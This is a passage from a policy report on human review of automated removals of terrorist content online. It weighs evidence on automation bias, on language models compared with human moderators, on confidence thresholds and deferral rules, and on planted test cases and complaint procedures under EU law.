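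Participants were more likely to accept a wrong provision if it closely resembled the right one than if it was irrelevant. This matters for content filters because, as a filter improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and those that remain are harder for a reviewer to notice. The journalist's video, which looks like propaganda for thirty seconds, is the kind of false positive that a tired moderator will confirm.

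Two experiments on other tasks focused on questions where the model had low confidence, which a provider would probably send to a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's two most likely answers gained 17.4 percentage points in accuracy when the model was right, but had no statistically significant gain when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checked factual claims, the forms of help that raised accuracy most when the model was right also lowered it most when the model was wrong, so they didn't improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and didn't lower it when the model was wrong.

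Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases that a court can decide because the defendant hasn't responded. The AI did better than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they had to check. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than the mistakes they accepted hurt them. On most requirements, they did at least as well as the AI alone.

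Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, report a similar result from a pilot at Google, where most of them work. A language model highlighted the passages in a post that might break a rule, and human raters' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. In both cases the reviewers could check the model's advice against a text in front of them, which a moderator can't do if the fact that would prove the filter wrong isn't on the screen.

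People also bring biases, which advice can reduce. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between consumers and merchants. Without help, they showed five kinds of bias towards the more powerful party. Suggestions that they believed came from an AI reduced most of these biases but amplified a few. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows how people respond to good advice labelled as AI, not how they respond to an AI's mistakes.

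Participants in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues spent at least ten times as long on a post as the moderators FRA heard about. Their median time was about three and a half minutes when shown a single correct suggestion and nearly four minutes when shown arguments on both sides, though this included writing reasons, which a moderator may not have to do. Even with that much time, more than half of those who saw a single wrong suggestion chose incorrectly.

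### Language models compared with moderators

If hurried people miss so many errors, a language model might give a provider a better second opinion. Early comparisons mostly measured whether models agreed with people. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues found that Google's models matched human verdicts on about 90% of 50,000 English comments, with 91.1% agreement for violent extremism. They treated the human verdicts as correct, so their comparison could not show a model to be more accurate than the raters.

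*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. The task was brand safety, or finding videos that advertisers don't want beside their ads. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98, and the two best models had 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall. Human review cost $974, compared with $28 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the two best models.

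The seven-point difference in F1 comes with a large difference in false positives. The precision and recall figures for the other top-scoring model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2%. The model's precision was still 0.84 because more than half of the test videos were risky. In the example of 10,949 flags, nine in ten of them false, a second check with those error rates would raise precision to about 29% if the model did it and about 82% if the reviewers did.

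The reviewers' score is probably too high. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand safety company, and the reviewers they tested had also labelled the videos. The models were scored against those labels, while a senior colleague scored the reviewers by checking a sample of their work. Some of the models' errors were real, though, such as when all six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. In another case, all six were right and the reviewer was wrong, because the models recognised a fictional serial killer.

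Ordinary posts are a harder test for classifiers because violations are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Conventional classifiers could not combine high precision with high recall in any language, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the classifiers' false positives were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

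The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers could use the scores to avoid reading most of the rest. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use AI to choose what people review and leave the decision to people. But the study's labels also came from people, who agreed with each other only moderately.

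In newer comparisons, models err in different directions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), gpt-5.4-mini left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while the older Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined cases in which two models were given the same policy and reached different decisions. Two of the paper's authors independently judged which model was right, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). When people disagree this much, a model's score against one person's labels depends partly on whose labels the researchers chose.

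All of these models are older or smaller than the best ones in December 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed. None of the studies compares a current model that receives the whole thread with a moderator who has 20 seconds and a clip, which is closer to the choice that large providers face. The model could well be more accurate in that comparison. That result would cast doubt on the value of the 20-second check, but it would not show that the model could replace the experts who spent time on the Pakistani parliament speech.

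### What happened when there were fewer moderators

In March 2020 the pandemic closed the offices where moderators worked, and the large platforms relied more on software to decide what to remove. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, compared with 6.1 million in the previous three months. According to the company's figures, users appealed about 325,000 of these removals and YouTube reversed roughly half, up from a quarter. Restored videos rose from about 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals.

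This episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on human review, and the European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Services Act later used it to argue that human intervention reduces mistakes. But besides having fewer reviewers, YouTube had also decided to accept less accurate removals so that harmful videos would not stay up, particularly in areas such as violent extremism. Both changes added errors, and the figures don't show how many each caused.

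With fewer moderators, Facebook, by contrast, acted on only about half as much suicide and self-injury material as in the previous quarter, because it relied heavily on people to review such posts. Those reviewers had also supplied material that helped its software find copies. Fewer moderators can therefore mean more wrong removals or more missed violations, depending on what the provider does with posts that nobody has time to check.

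More recent cuts have been deliberate. FRA's interviewees reported that lay-offs and outsourcing had accompanied increased automation. According to a Reuters report that Tonneau and colleagues cite, TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it moved towards AI moderation. It planned further cuts in Berlin and the UK in 2025.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and also removes more legitimate speech. Their results make this plausible, but they come from simulating a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones, not from measuring the effect of an actual cut in moderators. With the number of moderators that the platform reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. A large reduction required roughly 1,000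 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. If that is right, the same percentage cut in staff can have very different effects in different languages, which a company-wide average would not show.

The platforms' reversal rates don't show how the staff cuts have affected wrong removals, because a company that cuts staff may also change how it handles complaints. Measuring the effect would require independently labelled samples of removals from before and after a cut.

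### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Green goes further than saying that human checks often fail. He argues that requiring them can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

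1. Policies permit the use of flawed or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees their decisions.
2. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore leaves the flaws in place, while it reassures legislators and the public that the algorithm is safe to use.
4. It also shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.
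5. Legislators should therefore stop relying on human oversight as protection against harmful algorithms.

The first premise fits Article 5(3) of the terrorist content Regulation quite well. But Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which is human verification in this report's terms. So his evidence doesn't count against having people monitor a filter's error rate and adjust the filter.

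To support the second premise, Green cites automation bias and evidence that people overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. He also argues that if an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, it is odd to expect the staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong.

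That last point carries over poorly to content removal. A judge assessing a defendant's risk has to predict what the person will do, and neither she nor the algorithm can look it up. A moderator classifies something that already exists, and the decisive fact may be a caption she can read quickly. Providers also use filters because people can't review millions of posts, not only for greater accuracy. If a filter is wrong nine times out of ten, a person with more information than it has stands a fair chance of correcting it. But as models come to process captions and threads well, Green's structural point will apply to moderation too.

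Some evidence also counts against the premise. The court reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and Green cites a study in which American child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design could improve human oversight but says that by how much is an open empirical question. The premise is best read as a warning about how oversight usually works, since the successes came from settings where reviewers had time and access to the evidence.

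Even unreliable reviewers can be useful. In the example, reviewers who confirm half of the false flags still spare about 5,000 harmless posts. On this comparison, keeping the reviewers is better than running the same filter alone.

Green's third premise is an answer to this because it gives a reason to doubt the comparison. Without reviewers, a provider could hardly defend a filter with a precision of 9%, and an authority might insist on a better filter or no filter at all. With reviewers, the provider can say that a person approved every removal, although 85% of the removals are still wrong. Green's example is a 2016 judgment in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. Green argues that the court should have dealt directly with its doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness.

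It is harder to establish whether human oversight generally has this reassuring effect. Green supports the claim with well-chosen cases but does not compare what legislators approve with and without a human oversight requirement. The claim is still believable, because a human check is easy to promise and outsiders would find it difficult to test that promise.

The fourth premise rests partly on a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In content removal, the provider is liable for fines, which makes it harder to shift blame in this way. Internally, however, a contractor can still discipline a moderator for an error that was almost inevitable because the moderator had only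 20 seconds and the caption was missing.

Together, the replies show that the conclusion is too strong if it means that human checks are worthless, but Green's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He is right that an authority shouldn't treat the presence of reviewers as evidence that removals are accurate. His proposal would allow human oversight where an agency has evidence that it works and the public has approved its use. A provider can give such evidence if it has measured how often its reviewers confirm false flags, but not if it only reports how many moderators it employs.

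### When a person adds information and when only delay

A reviewer adds information when her decision depends on something the filter missed or misclassified. She may read the caption, listen to the voiceover or recognise a newspaper. If she reviews the same material as the filter and accepts its score as the answer, she only delays the decision. Other reviewers add something by interpreting the same material better than the filter does, but this advantage shrinks as the software improves.

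The value of human verification also depends on the category of content. If a rule forbids an image no matter who posts it, and the hash is correct, a reviewer can learn little by checking each new copy. But when the rule takes the purpose of a post into account, a newspaper may have posted one of the copies, and only checking that copy can reveal this.

Waiting for a human review does harm, and if the review adds no information, no benefit offsets that harm. More people may see propaganda if the post stays up until the review, while if it comes down first, the poster loses her audience for those hours, as in the protest example.

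Whether a longer check is better depends on what reviewers do with the time. In the example, the 10,949 flagged posts take about 61 hours to review at 20 seconds each and about 912 hours at five minutes each. Suppose the extra time lets reviewers read the thread and look at the account, and the share of false flags they confirm falls from 50% to 10%. The provider then spares about 4,000 more harmless posts, with roughly 13 extra minutes of work for each. At the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume for moderators, the extra time costs about $17,000, or a little over $4 per post spared. If reviewers instead spend the five minutes rewatching the same clip, the provider pays the same amount and the 4,000 posts still come down.

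## Designing oversight for content that needs context

Five-minute checks help mainly with posts whose category depends on context, so a provider has to identify those posts before anyone has looked at them. Existing systems typically use the classifier's confidence to do this, but confidence is poorly suited to identifying posts that need context.

### What a confidence threshold assumes

Three costs determine where the two usual thresholds should be. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged post is terrorist content. Leaving the post up costs *pM* on average, where *M* is the harm of a missed terrorist post. Removing it costs (1 − *p*)*W*, where *W* is the harm of a wrongful removal. Sending it to a reviewer who always decides correctly costs *R*. Review is then the cheapest option when

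*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*W*.

Suppose a provider counts a human review as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful removal as 10 and a missed terrorist post as 30. It should then leave up posts that score below about 0.03, remove those above 0.90 and have people review the rest. The journalist's video scored 0.96, so it is removed without anyone watching it. If someone at the company sets the figure for a wrongful removal at 50, the upper threshold rises to 0.98, and a reviewer watches the video before the provider decides whether to remove it.

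Some evidence does support routing posts by model confidence. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared ways of choosing posts for a simulated moderator and found that sending the posts with the least certain predictions worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

But the calculation is only correct if *p* is right for the post in question, not just on average for posts with that score. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.96 and exactly 960 are terrorist content, so the score is calibrated. Fifty of the posts come from accounts that present themselves as news outlets, and only 15 of those are terrorist content. The probability that a post is terrorist content is therefore 30% for these accounts and about 99.5% for the other 950 posts. No threshold can separate the two groups, because all 1,000 posts have the same score.

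Better calibration doesn't help a provider choose which posts to send for human review. *Safety-Flag* found all six of its general-purpose language models overconfident, and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 by adjusting one number per model. The adjustment left the ranking of the posts unchanged, so a provider with a fixed number of reviewers would have sent them the same posts. The ranking's usefulness also varies by model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), confidence was a useful guide to which decisions needed review for one model, Jev, but a much weaker guide for another, Laya.

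Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a cheap commercial model was least confident about the comments that divided people. On 142,658 comments, the model's confidence scored 0.46 at identifying the most divisive quarter, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yadav then counted the model's borderline answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, which raised the score to 0.75. The model's plain confidence was still better at identifying which automatic decisions were likely to be serious mistakes, so a provider may need one signal for divisive posts and another for risky ones.

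The narrower questions don't always help. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the gain was only from 0.56 to 0.61, and specialised toxicity classifiers didn't benefit at all. Disagreement is also different from missing context, since people who see the same incomplete clip may all agree and be wrong.

A provider could ask the model whether it has enough information to decide. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a platform policy and a post with a picture and text, and asked them this question. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100, while human experts scored 88.9. Spelling out the policy's rules raised no model's score by more than 5.5 points. When the picture, the text and the two together were each insufficient to decide the outcome, GPT-5.4 assessed the evidence correctly in 10.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.4%. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models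 make a decision even when the evidence is insufficient. However, both models also did badly when the picture, the text and the two together were each sufficient (16.2% and 8.2%), so they may be bad at judging whether evidence is sufficient at all.

Training may be part of the cause. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they couldn't properly answer. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a provider would want to confirm that on its own posts before relying on a model to ask for help.

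### Letting the machine act only on some kinds of case

In the example of the 1,000 posts, the provider could let the software remove the 950 and send the other 50 to a person. This is conditional delegation, in which people work out in advance which kinds of cases a model handles reliably, and the model acts only on those.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested conditional delegation with 240 crowdworkers, who chose keywords after seeing how a toxicity model handled comments containing them. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of the worker's keywords and the model rated it toxic. Precision was higher than with the model alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those it was trained on and on unfamiliar Reddit comments. Some of the best keywords were harmless words. "You" worked well on Wikipedia because the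 model was good at distinguishing comments that attacked someone from comments that simply addressed them.

The combination also beat a plain keyword filter on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was too weak there for any choice of keywords to compensate. Lai and colleagues report that the moderators of a Reddit forum where they ran a version of their model asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. A provider therefore has to test a model on the kind of posts it will handle.

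For terrorist content, it makes sense to define the kinds of case by facts that bear on the upload's purpose, not by keywords. These facts include whether the upload is a complete copy and whether anyone has added words to it. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Kind of case | What the software may do alone | What people do | Where the post is meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a verified image of child sexual abuse | Remove it | Check samples | Offline |
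| Complete copy of listed propaganda, with no added words and no sign of news, research or archiving | Remove it, once tests have shown this to be reliable | Check samples | Offline |
| Partial copy, or a copy with a caption, commentary or signs of a protected purpose | Flag it | Slow review | Online, but not recommended |
| New material that a classifier flags | Flag it | Quick look, then slow review if context matters | Online, but not recommended |
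| Copy of a video from an attack that has just happened | Remove it, once a person has seen the original | Review the copies with added words first | Offline for a fixed time |

Under these rules, a post that shows signs of journalism gets a human review but is not exempt from removal, so a propagandist who poses as a reporter can keep a post up only until someone reviews it.

The provider should have to show that the software is reliable on a kind of case before letting it remove those posts without human review. It can first have the software flag posts without removing them, and have people who know the context check a random sample of the flags. If they find no mistakes in 300 flags, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, since at an error rate of 1% the chance that all 300 would be correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000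 flags with no mistakes.

This test also applies to each language separately. If a provider can't find anyone to check 300 flags in Kurdish, it has no evidence that its software is reliable in Kurdish, and the software shouldn't remove context-dependent posts in that language on its own. Even where the software passes, it will still make some mistakes, such as removing a researcher's copy uploaded from a new account without explanation.

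### Training a model to defer

A provider can train a model to choose which posts to hand over to human reviewers, instead of writing the rules by hand. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and software share decisions, calls this learning to defer. Training minimises the sum of the machine's losses on the posts it decides and the human's losses on the posts it hands over. The model learns to hand over posts that people are likely to judge better than it does, such as satire in the survey's example, whereas a confidence threshold hands over any post that is hard for the model, even if it is equally hard for people.

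The method depends on how good the human decisions in the training data are. If they came from moderators who saw a clip for 15 seconds and did no better than the classifier on videos like the journalist's, the model would learn to decide on such videos without sending them to a person. A provider therefore has to improve human review before it trains a model to use it. If the provider treats the moderators' decisions as correct by definition, the training data will show no human errors, and the model will send too much content to human review.

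*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system. A language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and a small second model uses that answer and several measures of confidence to predict whether the verdict is wrong. With gpt-4o-mini on text posts, the combined cost of reviews and mistakes would have been $127 if the model were trusted every time. The best of the simple confidence measures sent 37% of items to people and raised the cost to $132, while the second model sent 16% and cut it to $38. On videos the savings were smaller, and some models showed none.

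The dollar figures reflect a business's losses, because Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers it would drive away. That estimate includes little of the harm to a journalist who loses a video. A provider that counted this harm would send more posts for review.

Their two "inconclusive" answers are the most useful part for content that needs context. When the policy is unclear, the case goes to the people who write the policy, because a moderator's guess would settle only one post. When evidence is missing, the case goes to a senior reviewer, which works only if the reviewer has more information than the model had.

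### What the reviewer sees and in what order

Moderators interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described missing context as a daily problem, and standard review tools may not display everything relevant. Spending extra time on a hard case can also hurt moderators' performance ratings. Most of the minimum conditions for a real check depend on what information the review tools display and how employers measure the work.

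For the journalist's video, the screen should show the caption, a transcript of her voiceover and where the propaganda appears in the two minutes of footage. It should also show the replies, the account's recent posts, and the rule with its exception for news reporting beside it. A reviewer who sees all this could recognise the video as a report in well under five minutes.

Reviewers should not see the classifier's score until they have recorded a judgement and the main fact behind it. In the experiments on human verification, wrong verdicts misled many people, while evidence without a verdict did no harm. The screen can therefore mark the thirty seconds of video to look at, as long as it doesn't add a label and score such as "terrorism, 0.96". Hiding the score only partly solves the problem, because reviewers still know that something put the video in their queue. Mixing in some unflagged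 posts would make a video's presence there a weaker sign that it had been flagged.

Which rule a post breaks and whether to remove it should be separate questions. In the reporting experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, seeing arguments on both sides made people more accurate but not more lenient. When the AI had suggested too broad a provision, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

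Providers should match reviewers to posts by region as well as language. A Moroccan moderator may read an Iraqi post fluently but miss that it quotes a well-known song. Reviewers who know a region can also have loyalties there, though, so it is better to choose the second reviewer from somewhere else.

Using a second reader whenever the first disagrees with the filter is expensive, because nine in ten flags are false and a good reader will disagree with the filter most of the time. It is cheaper to use a second reader only when the first wants to remove a post, and a third when those two disagree. None of them should see the others' answers.

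Suppose a fifth of the 10,949 flags in the running example need context, and that these consist of 190 terrorist posts and 2,000 others. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 90% of the terrorist posts and wrongly confirm 10% of the rest.

| | Terrorist posts removed | Other posts removed | Extra reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 171 | 200 | None |
| Second reader for proposed removals, third if they disagree | 169 | 38 | 47 hours |

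For 47 hours of work, the provider avoids 162 wrongful removals and loses about two correct ones, provided that the readers make different mistakes.

Moderators also need to be able to escalate cases without a quota. At 15 seconds an item, a moderator sees 240 flags an hour. If a fifth of them need context, the moderator has 48 cases to escalate, so the limit of one an hour that FRA heard about is far too low. Without a limit, some moderators will escalate mildly difficult cases. The provider can address this by telling moderators the outcomes of the cases they escalate, and by planning for enough reviewers with more time to handle the share of cases that need it.

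### Where the post is while it waits

Even when review is good, the provider must decide what to do with a post before the review takes place. It can remove the post, leave it up or reduce its visibility, and each choice does a different kind of harm if it turns out to be wrong.

Let *q* be the share of flags in a given class that are right. While flagged posts wait for review, removing them keeps harmless posts offline in a share 1 − *q* of cases, and leaving them up keeps terrorist content online in a share *q*. Removing first is the better choice only if an hour of a terrorist post online does more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as much harm as an hour of a harmless post offline.

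That ratio is about 10.5 for the filter in the running example, but only about one nineteenth for a class in which 95% of flags are right. The kind of post also matters. Footage of an attack an hour ago can spread very widely by the evening, so removing it before review may be justified even when many flags are wrong. Leaving a two-year-old propaganda film up for one more afternoon does little extra damage, and a notice of a protest that evening is only useful if people see it before the protest.

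If a post's harm and value are both proportional to its number of viewers, reducing its visibility can never do better on average than the better of removing it and leaving it up. Suppose reduced visibility cuts the audience by 80%. It then does 80% of the damage of a wrongful removal if the post is legitimate, and 20% of the damage of leaving it up if it is propaganda.

In many cases, a provider prevents more harm than it causes when it stops recommending a flagged post but leaves it visible to followers. Recommendations mostly bring a post to strangers, whom a propagandist wants to reach, while a journalist's regular followers can still find her video on her page. This approach works badly against a recruiter who sends the link to a closed group.

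The uploader should know about any of these measures, because she may have the missing fact. At the Oversight Board's urging, Meta began letting users add context that automation may have missed, or edit a post before a possible automated removal. A platform can easily ask a question such as "Is this news reporting?" The answer can move the post into the slow queue and give the reviewer something to check, but it shouldn't decide the case, since a recruiter can lie.

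Interim measures also need a time limit. If a restriction lapses after, say, 24 hours unless somebody has reviewed the post, the provider has a reason to employ enough reviewers. If it continues without review, it becomes a removal that nobody decided on. For attack footage, the block could instead continue past the deadline without review, provided a named manager renews it.

### How many hours it takes

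Reviewing all 10,949 flags takes about 46 hours at 15 seconds each, or 912 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers check every flag quickly and send only the cases that need context to slow review, the total time depends almost entirely on the number of those cases.

| Share of flags that need context | Quick look at all flags | Slow review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 hours | 91 hours | 137 hours |
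| 20% | 46 hours | 182 hours | 228 hours |
| 50% | 46 hours | 456 hours | 502 hours |

At 20%, the whole procedure, including the second and third readers, takes about 275 hours. At $20 an hour, it costs about $5,500, compared with $18,200 for giving every flag one slow review.

Quick review is the weak point, because a moderator can't watch a two-minute video in 15 seconds. Software should send posts with captions, added speech or signs of journalism straight to slow review, so that a hurried moderator doesn't have to spot them. For other posts, the moderator should be free to clear a post or pass it on, but should remove it only if it falls into one of the delegated categories.

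The same arithmetic applies to a very large platform. TikTok would need 1,000 extra reviewers to spend thirty seconds on each automated removal. Those reviewers could instead spend five minutes on one removal in ten, which would be a much better use of their time if TikTok can identify the removals that most need review.

### Sampling the removals nobody checked

Because nine in ten removals go unchecked, the provider needs another way to find out how many are wrong. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that reviewers see only the posts the system sends them. Their decisions therefore provide no information about the posts it handles alone, and a model that learns from those decisions can keep making mistakes that are never corrected. They propose reserving some reviews for posts chosen for what the system can learn from them. For measuring errors,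 a random sample is the safest choice.

To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the provider has to check

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. If it expects 5% of removals to be wrong and wants to know the figure to within one percentage point, *n* is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. If the true rate turns out to be 20%, the same sample gives a margin of 1.8 points, which is still good enough to show that something is badly wrong.

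The provider needs a sample of that size for each language, since an average can hide a language in which most removals are mistakes. For the 24 official EU languages, this means 43,800 checks, or 3,650 hours at five minutes each. Five full-time reviewers could do that in half a year. Even if finding out the context took half an hour per case, about 27 reviewers would be enough. The large platforms can't plausibly claim they can't afford this. A language with few removals needs fewer checks. If there were only 2,000 removals in the period, about 955 checks would be enough.

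As with any measurement of accuracy, the people who check the sampled decisions need more facts than the software or the human reviewer had, and they shouldn't know which of the two made each decision.

### Planted cases

Random samples show how often removals are wrong, but planting test posts with known answers in the review queue is a quicker way to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. Useful test posts are hard cases on which experts have already agreed, such as a real news report that quotes thirty seconds of propaganda. An obviously harmless video would test only basic attention. The queue also needs planted propaganda, because otherwise reviewers could pass by clearing everything.

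If a reviewer confirms the flags on 10 of 100 planted harmless posts, the best estimate is that she confirms 10% of false flags, give or take six percentage points. The provider can use that figure directly to calculate how much its reviewers add to precision.

A quick reviewer who sees 1,500 items a day, 2% of them planted, reaches 100 planted cases in less than four days. A slow reviewer who sees 80 items a day would need more than two months, so it is better to combine a team's results when review is slow. In either case, the results are better evidence about working conditions than about individuals. If a whole team misses the same news reports, the likely cause is the screen or the time limit. Disciplining the moderators won't help, and it would teach them to look for planted cases rather than for mistakes.

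### Language models as second reviewers

A language model could do some of this reading far more cheaply. In the running example, if a model reviewed the filter's 9,999 false flags and wrongly confirmed 10% of them, about 1,000 would remain. A second model with the same error rate would reduce that to about 100 if its errors were independent of the first model's, but only to about 500 if it repeated half of the first model's mistakes.

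Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to a choice between "remove" and "keep", where two wrong answers are always the same, but the pattern suggests that two excellent models may often miss each other's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

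A review by a different model can still help catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model plus one by another found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

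A second reviewer can also be strongly biased in one direction. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Llama 4 flagged 23% when its prompt included typical examples of violations, and 49% when the examples came with context. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%. A provider should test a model on the same planted cases it gives its staff before using the model as a second reviewer.

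The labelling method of Lu and colleagues suggests a way to use models despite their shared errors. They asked each of two models for a verdict twice and sent every case with any disagreement to experts. Experts also audited a random 300 of the cases on which all four verdicts agreed, to look for shared mistakes. A provider could do the same with flagged posts, sending disagreements to human reviewers and auditing a sample of the rest, since models can agree and still be wrong.

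For posts that need context, the facts in the prompt matter more than the number of models. Four models judging the same thirty-second clip have no more information about the journalist's purpose than one does. A model may be more useful if it transcribes the voiceover, translates the replies and finds the account's earlier reports, and leaves the verdict to the reviewer.

### Small providers

A small provider has too few specialists, but it usually gets few flags too. A forum that gets 40 flags a day can spend five minutes on each and finish in a little over three hours, so it doesn't need quick reviews or automatic removal. If it makes 500 removals a year, it can recheck all of them instead of a sample.

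Small providers have difficulty with expertise and languages. According to FRA, they are likely to defer entirely to the authorities' assessment, and the prospect of being designated as "exposed" to terrorist content can lead providers to remove too much. Several small services could share a panel of reviewers who between them know Arabic, Turkish and Russian. FRA also lists training projects for providers among its examples of good practice. A small provider that buys a filter should first run it without letting it remove anything, because the vendor's precision figure probably comes from a test with far more terrorist content than the provider's service will receive.

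Such a forum may have nobody available to review flagged posts overnight. The setting that determines what happens to a post until morning is then the most important one in the system, and the provider should choose it for each kind of case rather than accept the vendor's default.

### When an attack or a protest fills the queue

Suppose 20 slow reviewers together handle 240 posts an hour, and on a normal day 200 arrive each hour. After an attack, 600 arrive each hour. Eight hours later, 2,880 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 hours for review. Fixed thresholds make this worse because they send the same kinds of post to review however long the queue is.

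Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to human review only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to the machine is greater than the harm of making other posts wait longer. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. They cite figures showing that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer, so some rationing of review is unavoidable. Their model assumes that a reviewer always discovers the truth, an assumption that is least likely to hold in a crisis.

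The rule also doesn't specify what the machine does with the posts it keeps. After one person has watched the attack video, a provider could block only copies of it and leave the thresholds for everything else unchanged, rather than removing everything its tools flag, as in the protest example from FRA's interviews. Reviewers could then start with the posts that lose their value soonest, such as live reporting and notices of where to find shelter, and leave the old propaganda films until the queue is shorter.

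## Complaints and outside supervision

Some removals will be wrong whatever filter and reviewers a provider uses, and the user then has to object. The European Union's terrorist content Regulation requires "effective" safeguards that ensure accuracy and avoid the removal of material that isn't terrorist content, so such complaints shouldn't be a provider's main protection against a filter's mistakes. Checking a removal afterwards helps meet this requirement only if the provider uses the result to change the filter.

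Suppose a filter removes 20 news reports because each includes part of the same propaganda film, and all 20 journalists complain. If the provider only restores the reports, the filter will remove the next such report too. If the provider also changes the rule so that partial copies go to a reviewer first, the complaints prevent later removals, and the provider can fairly count complaints as part of an effective safeguard.

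The wording of the Regulation supports this distinction. Article 5(3) requires safeguards and Article 10 separately requires a complaint mechanism, so the mechanism can hardly be all that Article 5(3) requires. Recital 33 calls complaint procedures "a necessary safeguard", which doesn't imply that they are sufficient. Restoring material two weeks later also doesn't "avoid" its removal.

### What a user can demand

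Under Article 10, a user can complain when a provider removes her post through its specific measures. The provider must examine every complaint, report the outcome within two weeks and give reasons if it rejects the complaint. It must restore the post if the removal was "unjustified". This word could bring back some of what the 2018 draft meant by "well-founded", because a user could argue that the provider had no adequate reason to remove her post. The provider would probably answer that terrorist content stays offline even if the original reason for removing it was poor. The provider may also keep a lawful post offline if the post breaks the provider's terms.

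Article 10 doesn't specify who must examine the complaint. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does for online platforms, apart from small ones. Its Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave these decisions entirely to software.

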